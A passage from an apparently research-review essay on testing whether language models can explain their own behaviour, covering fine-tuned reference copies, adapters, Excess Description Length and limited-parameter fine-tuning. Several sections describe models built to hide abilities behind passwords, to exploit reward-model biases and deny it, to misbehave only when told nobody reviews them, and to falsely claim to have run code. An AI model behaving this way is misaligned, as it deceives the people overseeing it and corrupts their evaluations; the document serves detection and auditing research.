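That experiment can't show whether the explanations depend on how closely the copy's behaviour matches the labels or how closely it matches the original's, because the original supplied the labels. The researchers therefore generated new labels at every training step, making a chosen share agree with the copy's current behaviour and the rest wrong. The explanations followed the copy when at least 70% of the labels agreed with its behaviour. At 60% or below, their match with both models collapsed. The copy behaved like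 the original in about half of cases at every setting, so its similarity to the original can't explain the difference.

They also replaced Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agree with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Even after training entirely on Llama's labels, the copy's explanations matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's, although the match with its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 70%. The researchers had used a higher learning rate for the changing labels, because at their usual rate even many wrong labels did little damage. The threshold therefore probably depends on the training settings.

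The strongest evidence against the proposal comes from varying the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Guo and colleagues tried six rates and found that the coupling grew stronger at higher ones. The proposal predicts the opposite, because at higher rates the copy drifted further from the original and the original's labels fitted it less well. The match with both models fell, but the match with the original fell faster. At the lowest rate, there was no coupling. Guo and colleagues leave this pattern as an open problem, but suggest that large steps may encourage the model to reuse its answering process when it explains.

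### Good for self-explanation, bad for a reference

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants a model to explain itself. In *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay dated 2024 that discusses later work, Li notes that training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour enough to make the training labels false. The developer can regenerate the labels continuously, regenerate them from time to time, or keep the old ones and hope that the behaviour doesn't change too much. The coupling suggests that keeping the old labels can work.

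It also held when other training changed the model at the same time. Guo and colleagues trained a copy to explain its answers to hint questions while also training it to answer nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal". Although they gave it no explanations for the nonsense questions, it explained its behaviour on them correctly 90.5% of the time. A copy that hadn't seen those questions was right about that behaviour only at chance. In further tests, explanations also reflected changes caused by training on blunt refusals and on unusually warm replies, which make models more likely to agree with users.

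By contrast, an evaluator who wants a reference for the original model needs the copy's explanations to describe the original, but the coupling shifts them towards describing the copy. The evaluator should keep the original's labels, because regenerating them from the copy's current behaviour would train the copy to describe itself even more closely.

In the hint experiment, scoring the copy against itself instead of the original would add an error of about 10 points to an explanation gap of at least 60. The untrained model, with a few worked examples in its prompt, gave the correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time across the three tasks. The error is modest compared with the whole gap, but an evaluator who has already subtracted the gains from better prompts and from training an honest model may have fewer than 10 points left to explain.

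Drift can also distort the results for one kind of case more than another. On the Reddit disputes, when the researchers scored the copy against its own behaviour, it recognised cases where the cue had changed the judgement and cases where it hadn't about equally well. When they scored it against the original's behaviour, it did much worse on cases where the cue had changed the judgement than on cases where it hadn't. An evaluator who used that copy as a reference would underestimate how well a model can report that a cue influenced it.

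### Scoring only the cases where the models agree

The simplest remedy is to run both models with and without each cue and keep only the cases where their pairs of answers match. The same explanation is then correct for both models. For a fair comparison, the evaluator also has to score the default explanations on this smaller set.

Discarding the cases where the fine-tuned copy disagrees with the original can remove a lot of data. In Guo and colleagues' hint experiment, the copy trained to stay close to the original agreed with it in about 80% of held-out cases. Without that constraint, agreement fell to about 54% during training, so an evaluator would have to discard nearly half of the cases.

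The discarded cases are also unusual. Without the restraint, nearly all of the drift occurred in the first 1,000 training steps and in answers given with the hint, so the filter mostly removes cases in which training changed how the model responds to hints. Suppose a hint swayed the original on 200 of 1,000 questions but no longer sways the copy on 100 of those. Filtering leaves 900 questions but only 100 swayed answers. The reference's score then excludes the other 100, which may include the cases where the hint's influence was weakest and hardest to report.

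Some of the disagreement may come from chance rather than drift, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one particular alternative otherwise, two runs of it will agree on a single question about 90% of the time, and on both the hinted and unhinted versions about 82% of the time. Running the original twice shows how much disagreement to expect without training. But chance alone can't explain the coupling, because it wouldn't make the explanations match the copy more often than the original.

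Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for this check. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of a model on explanations of hint questions together with real conversations. Its behaviour on the hint questions drifted, but its average MMLU score fell by only 0.74 points. A model can change many individual answers without much effect on its average, and MMLU doesn't include hints.

Even if the original model and its fine-tuned copy respond the same way to one cue, they may respond differently to others. For example, training might leave the response to the hint unchanged but make the copy more sensitive to the order of the options. If the copy's explanation mentions the order, the evaluator also needs to test that claim on the original.

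### Holding the copy near the original

An evaluator can instead limit the drift during training, as the second part of the loss does. This requires the original model's answer probabilities for many cases like those in the test, and it doesn't directly restrain the copy's behaviour on anything else. Even with this limit, the copy differed from the original on about a fifth of the cases in the hint experiment.

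The restraint leaves fewer cases in which the copy differs from the original, but it has the awkward side effect of making explanations in those cases more likely to describe the copy. A copy trained without the restraint describes the original better than it describes itself, perhaps because it has learned the pattern in the original's records as an outside model would. That copy might be a more accurate guide to the original's behaviour, but its success would be weaker evidence that the original could have explained itself.

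Gentler training may avoid some of this trade-off. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA adapters of different ranks while keeping the copy's behaviour close to the original's. A higher rank gives the adapter more weights to train. Up to rank 80, the explanations fitted the original at least as well as the copy. At rank 96 they began to fit the copy better, and the gap widened through rank 256. At every rank, behaviour drifted less than with full fine-tuning. A small adapter or a low learning rate therefore looks safer for a reference, although either may teach the copy to explain less well. The evaluator can compare several settings on separate practice cases and choose the copy whose explanations best match the original's recorded behaviour.

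### Attaching the adapter only for the explanation

The evaluator can also leave the adapter off while the model answers and switch it on only for the explanation. The original model then produces the behaviour, so training can't have changed that behaviour.

*Split Personality Training* tested this arrangement on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. With the adapter on, the model reviewed each answer and ended with a pass or a fail. The paper compared two ways of using the adapter. In the simpler one, the adapter is active while the model rereads the conversation and writes the review, so the reviewer's internal activity as it reads the answer differs from that of the original model, which wrote it. In the masked version, the adapter affects only the text after a marker that opens the review, so the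 reviewer works from the original model's own activity.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter active throughout | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Masked, trained on the ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Masked, trained on the tested model's own answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

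Leaving the original model's activity untouched lowered the score by about 9 to 11 points. The researchers suggest that an adapter active during reading may learn to amplify signs of misconduct, which the review can then detect. The masked version can't do this. They trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the request, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

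The masked version can reuse the original model's stored computation instead of processing the conversation again. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a similar adapter, which a short sequence of tokens switches on. Its evaluation step ran up to 35 times faster than an ordinary adapter's, but the adapter sometimes needed a higher rank to perform well.

Freezing the original model may also improve the explanations. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a reporting adapter on top of a model with a planted behaviour, and froze the weights that encoded the behaviour. When they also trained those weights, the model's reports of the behaviour collapsed.

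Switching the adapter on late doesn't remove every source of error in self-explanations. The adapter is active when the model predicts what the original model would have answered without a hint, so the prediction may be the answer that the adapted model would choose. The evaluator still has to run the original model without the hint and score the explanation against that result.

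## How much training is needed, and whether it reveals or teaches

Researchers have used anything from one example to tens of thousands to bring out hidden abilities or to train models to explain themselves.

| Study | Purpose of the training | Examples used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Undo planted locks | 1, shown up to 64 times | Full password score or better |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Undo planted locks, long answers | 1, shown 256 to 1,024 times | Often most of what fine-tuning can recover |
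| Greenblatt and colleagues | Undo planted locks, one-letter answers | A few hundred | Most of the hidden performance |
| Hase and Potts | Reveal cues in reasoning | 640 or 1,000 questions, up to six rounds | G-mean up 31 to 48 points |
| Turpin and colleagues | Acknowledge cues in reasoning | 3,352 | 8% → 43% acknowledged |
| Goel and colleagues | Report a planted topic | 4,660 copies of a model | 1.21 → 4.76 out of 5 |
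| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict the effect of prompt edits | 28,330 investigations | 50% → 65% and 86.5% on two hint tests (Qwen3-8B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Predict one's own responses | About 30,000 | 32.6% → 49.4% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Describe internal features | About 32,000 | 71% of the judge's score reached with all the data |
| Doi and colleagues | Name the most influential word | 50,000 | More faithful in 15 of 18 comparisons |

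These numbers aren't directly comparable. Each example in Goel and colleagues' study is a separately trained copy of a model, while in the auditing game it is one answer shown many times. Most of the studies also don't report the minimum amount of data needed, only the amount used. Turpin and colleagues might have got the same result with 300 examples. Greenblatt and colleagues varied the amount and found that 512 examples weren't much better than 4 on tasks with long answers.

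### Permission, format and a new mapping

Much of the variation in how much training is needed probably comes from differences in what the model has to learn. A password-locked model already gives strong answers when it sees the password, so training only has to get it to give them without the password, and one example can be enough.

A model may also need to learn what kind of answer the evaluator wants. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and that a single example may be enough to show which one is wanted. "Why did you answer A?" is similarly ambiguous, because it could be a request for evidence that A is correct or for whatever pushed the model towards A.

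The untrained Qwen3-8B may have had a problem of this kind. Li and colleagues found that when removing the hint changed the model's answer, the model predicted the new answer correctly only 10.3% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the other three letters at random. A few examples showing that answers often change might have removed much of this shortfall without teaching the model anything about its own processing.

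Describing an internal feature requires more training, because the model has to learn which words go with which vectors. Qwen also had to learn to translate Llama's vectors. With 0.8% of the data, Qwen reached only 24% to 66% of its final scores, compared with 71% to 89% for Llama. On whole activity vectors, Qwen scored about 10 with that much data, while the untrained Llama scored 43.3.

A model's ability to answer questions can matter as well as its familiarity with the vectors. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with features from Gemma-2-9B, that model scored 43.5 on the judge's scale after training. An instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, although the features came from the original model. The researchers attribute this to abilities gained from instruction tuning. So a model can have the best access to the information and still need more training than a related model to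 report it.

### Why little training is weak evidence of a latent ability

When training on a few examples improves a model a lot, people often infer that the ability was latent, because so little data couldn't have taught it. This is reasonable for a complicated skill like programming. One example couldn't teach a model to program, so a model that programs well after training on one must have already known how.

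But models also learn easy tasks quickly, as the honest models' tic-tac-toe scores showed in the auditing game. Similarly, a copy that learned from a few examples to name the professor's remark every time could appear to have had insight into itself all along.

The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned from them. A yes-or-no label gives one bit of information to a model that initially assigns the two answers equal probability. A 150-word explanation that gives the model 2 bits per word provides 300 bits, as much as 300 such labels. One long example can therefore teach a model a lot, especially if training repeats it hundreds of times.

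Even an ability that takes a lot of data to bring out may have been present already. All the models in Greenblatt and colleagues' toy task had the ability, but those locked from the start were harder to unlock than those locked later. Among those locked later, the models trained on more locking data were harder to unlock.

### Counting bits instead of examples

Donoway and colleagues propose Excess Description Length (EDL), which estimates how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training data. Information counts as useful if it helps the model predict new cases.

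The calculation starts from the loss on each label, which is the ordinary training loss for supervised fine-tuning, measured in bits. If the model gives a label probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit for a label given 50%, about 0.1 bit for one given 93%, and 6.6 bits for one given 1%.

To explain why these costs measure information, the paper imagines Alice sending labels to Bob. Alice has the questions and their labels, but Bob has only the questions. Both have the same model and the same training procedure. Alice sends the first label in a code that uses fewer bits for labels the model expects. They each train their copy of the model on that label, so the copies stay identical, and she uses the updated model to encode the next one. After $n$ labels, the total cost is

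$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of label $y_i$ for question $x_i$, and $\theta_{i-1}$ are the model's weights just before it trains on that label. MDL stands for minimum description length. Training may then continue for more passes through the data. If the finished model pays an average of $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits for each label on new cases, then

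$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The subtraction removes the cost of whatever the model still can't predict after training, such as random variation in the labels.

Suppose two models each learn from 100 yes-or-no labels about whether removing a hint changes an answer. Both start at 1 bit per label and finish at 0.1 bit per new label. Model A pays 1 bit for each of the first five labels and 0.1 bit for each one after that. Model B improves steadily, so its cost falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.1 and averages 0.55. Then

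$$\text{EDL}_A = (5\times1 + 95\times0.1) - 100\times0.1 = 4.5\text{ bits},$$

$$\text{EDL}_B = 100\times0.55 - 100\times0.1 = 45\text{ bits}.$$

The two models have the same score before training and the same score after it, so their explanation gaps are identical. But model B absorbed ten times as much information from the examples. Model A's result is more like what Donoway and colleagues expect when training elicits an ability, and model B's is more like what they expect when training teaches one.

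They also expect that in elicitation, the EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because later examples mostly repeat what the model has already worked out. In teaching, it can rise for a while, because a model may need to learn several parts of a skill before it can use any of them on new cases.

### What EDL can miss in explanations

An ordinary explanation contains a lot of wording unrelated to its claim. Learning that wording adds bits, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that give the answer. For "Without the hint, my answer would change to B", these would be "change" and "B".

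This doesn't remove the effect of a strong initial bias. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B nearly always said that removing a hint would change its answer. If such a model gives "no" a probability of 1%, each early "no" in the training data takes 6.6 bits to encode. Training may correct the bias within a few examples, but EDL will still include the extra bits as if the model had learned something about hints. An evaluator could adjust the balance between the two answers before training starts and measure EDL from there.

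The shuffled explanations described earlier provide another check. If labels are completely random, there is no pattern to learn, and EDL should be close to zero however long training lasts. Shuffled explanations still have a consistent format and share of admissions, so their EDL should roughly equal the part of the total that comes from learning those two things.

EDL is an average over all cases, so it can also miss rare causes. If a model learns to recognise a cause that matters in 2% of cases, and this saves 1 bit each time, the average saving is only 0.02 bits per case. An evaluator worried about one kind of concealment needs a separate set of cases for it.

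Unsuccessful training can also produce a small EDL, because the formula compares the loss early in training with the finished model's loss, not with the lowest loss it could have reached. If a copy learns almost nothing because the explanations are too hard for it to imitate, its low EDL doesn't show whether the ability was latent. A related measure, surplus description length, uses the lowest achievable loss instead, but that loss is unknown for an ordinary model.

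The result also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate, so comparisons between models need identical settings. EDL varies too with the examples an evaluator draws and the order in which the model sees them. So far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

The hardest problem is that a low EDL can result from either a latent ability or an easy rule. A model that learns to name the professor every time absorbs very few bits, because it could already recognize and name a professor and the examples only had to supply the rule. Whether this counts as eliciting or teaching is partly a matter of definition, but either way the low EDL isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

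### Experiments that control what the model already knows

The best evidence for EDL comes from experiments in which researchers taught models the relevant skill in advance. In one experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarise, models first learned multiplication with a particular notation for the operator. This cut the information they needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. Because the researchers controlled the models' earlier training, the difference can't simply be due to one task being easier.

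*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies EDL to several model families, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. Sometimes a few bits from one example recover a large part of a model's best score. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, but not self-explanation, where researchers would find it much harder to establish beforehand whether the model had the ability.

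*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, limited the number of weights that training could change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of weights grew, the recovered share followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Because 10 to 100 weights can't store much new knowledge, elicitation is the more plausible explanation for tasks that normally require a lot of knowledge. Elicitation is a less convincing explanation when the task is a simple rule, which needs very little storage.

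### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the same idea to look for behaviours that a model rarely shows. They train on examples of a behaviour but update only a random fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden situation should need fewer of its weights updated to start showing it everywhere.

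Write $e(M_{t,p}, D)$ for how strongly model $M$ shows the behaviour in dataset $D$ after $t$ training steps that update a fraction $p$ of the weights. The recovery ratio compares this with the result of updating all of them:

$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p}, D)}{e(M_{t,1}, D)}.$$

The researchers usually trained for 100 steps and repeated the measurement at several fractions. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. The useful range is in between, often somewhere from 3% to 25%.

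A ratio means little without a control, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. As a control, the evaluator can train a similar model believed to lack the behaviour, or train the same model on other behaviours it is believed to lack.

In the simplest test, the researchers built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their replies. One ignored clear dangers in the user's plans, and another left tasks unfinished. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour. Limited-parameter fine-tuning on 450 examples could, although the examples never included the instruction that triggered the misbehaviour. The model that left tasks unfinished was an exception to the usual range, as it differed most from its control when training updated 10% to 50% of the weights.

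The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, using 200 examples on related topics instead of the exact hidden behaviour. For one model, trained to be sceptical of certain AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks. However, the researchers picked these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly compared with Qwen3-14B, so the method might do less well on others.

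The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is more interesting because nobody had planted the behaviour. An earlier search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained it on examples of each behaviour, updating 5% of the adapter's weights. The recovery ratio was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for the other two.

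The controls aren't perfectly matched. Developers probably train a model much harder to avoid recommending hard drugs than to avoid overstating what it has done, and undoing that training may require more weights. This objection applies less to a comparison using Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations. Gemma learned to do so in single replies using fewer weights than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence. The exact share of weights needed is uncertain. With the same training examples, Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights to show distress fully in one comparison, while 5% was enough in another.

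Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour and can't reveal what triggers that behaviour.

### What it would take to apply the method to explanations

These experiments test behaviours that a judge can recognise in any single reply, but a good explanation should name the hint if and only if it mattered in that case. With few trainable weights, a model might learn to mention hints all the time, which would look like success if the judge only checked for mentions. The score should therefore again be the rate of true admissions minus the rate of false ones.

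The recovery ratio would also need changing, because it assumes that the model hardly shows the behaviour before training. In the invented example from the scoring section, the default explanations score 0.19 on this difference and the fine-tuned reference scores 0.70, so the ratio is already 0.27 with no training at all. A better measure is the share of the improvement that limited training recovers:

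$$R' = \frac{S_p - S_{\text{default}}}{S_1 - S_{\text{default}}}.$$

Here $S_p$ is the score after updating a fraction $p$ of the weights. If the limited copy scores 0.45, the original ratio is 0.64, but $R'$ is only 0.51.

The proposed experiment with locked self-explanations would provide a model with a hidden ability and a control model without one. Shuffled explanations could serve as a control dataset, since learning their format should take about as many weights as learning that of the real ones. If limited training on the real explanations raised the locked model's score much more than the control model's, that would be better evidence of a latent ability than a large gap after full fine-tuning.

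The compute needed is manageable for small models. Each limited-training run in the Qwen3-8B experiments took 14 to 89 minutes on one GPU, so an evaluator could test several fractions on both models, with repeats, in a few days.

### Very small trained vectors

*Introspection Adapters* found that adding one fixed vector to a model's internal activity more than doubled the rate of correct reports of planted behaviours. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar improvement in a different kind of self-report. The researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect and name it. They then trained a single vector, which is always added to the activity at one point in the network, and tested it on 100 concepts left out of training.

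The vector improved detection of concepts planted across a wide range of layers, including layers after the one where the vector was added. It improved the model's ability to name those concepts over a narrower range. Detection still worked best in largely the same places, so the researchers think the vector strengthened existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones. They think it mainly made the model more assertive, lowering its threshold for reporting what it could already detect.

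This interpretation supports the idea that little more than a cautious way of answering holds back some self-reports. However, yes-or-no detection results are easy to misread. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found that in small models, planting a concept made "yes" more likely regardless of the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift towards "yes" on the detection question had a 0.999 correlation with the shift on a factual question whose correct answer was "no".

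That bias could make a trained vector's results misleading. Suppose a planted concept slightly raises the score for "yes" on every question, but not by enough to change the answer. A vector that makes the model slightly more likely to say "yes" could then change the answer only when a concept was planted. Detection would improve with few false alarms, even though the model had no information about the concept. The earlier studies of large Claude models didn't show this bias, so the problem may not affect every model. Naming the right concept is better evidence, because a general tendency to say "yes" can't produce the right name.

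A small vector doesn't prove that an ability was latent either. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per weight in teaching. A vector of 5,000 numbers might therefore absorb at least 50 bits before its size became a limitation, which is more than the 45 bits that model B absorbed in the invented example. A vector this small can't teach a large body of knowledge, but it could teach a simple rule about when to say "yes". Its size is also weak evidence of how much data it took to find.

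### Planning the data for a reference

An evaluator can learn more from a learning curve than from one training run. To produce the curve, the evaluator trains separate copies of the model on, say, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, with the same settings, and scores each copy on the same practice cases. The evaluator should do the same with a control model and with shuffled explanations. In the invented example, the curves might look like this, where each score is again the difference between true and false admissions of influence.

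| Training examples | Copy of the original | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

After 300 training examples, the copy has nearly reached its limit and leads the other model by 0.28. After 3,000, it leads by only 0.08, so an evaluator who used only the largest training set might conclude that the original had almost no advantage in explaining itself. The early lead suggests that the copy started with something useful, but this could be the ability to answer the question again without the hint, or just greater familiarity with the format.

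The examples should cover many kinds of cause. If there are 20 kinds and each example shows one at random, it takes 72 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues use this coupon-collecting problem to illustrate why some skills improve suddenly as the data come to cover all their parts. Choosing the examples deliberately would reduce the number needed to 20. A hundred questions with the same professor's remark would mostly teach the same thing. The practice cases also need to include kinds of cause that are missing from the examples, since a curve measured only on familiar kinds may level off while the copy still explains new ones badly.

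Before training, the evaluator should also choose a rule for when to stop adding data. A reasonable rule is to stop after two consecutive triplings of the data each fail to raise the score on new kinds of cause by more than a fixed amount. That amount can't be smaller than the smallest difference the test can measure. With 200 swayed and 800 unswayed answers, a score of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.06. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take almost nine times as many cases, though comparing copies on the same cases may reduce the number needed.

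A curve may also level off because the examples are bad. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that the judge had scored 0. They attributed about 44% of the failures to poor reference descriptions, 28% to clear mistakes by the trained model, and 11% to errors by the judge. Most of the rest involved features that were active too rarely to describe well. More examples of the same quality wouldn't have fixed the faulty references.

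Before accepting a plateau as the model's limit, the evaluator should recheck a sample of the labels and try training on explanations rewritten in the model's own words. If the curve rises again, the original examples were limiting the copy's performance. If it stays flat, the evaluator can use the smallest training set that reached the plateau, which gives the copy less opportunity to learn something new or drift from the original model.
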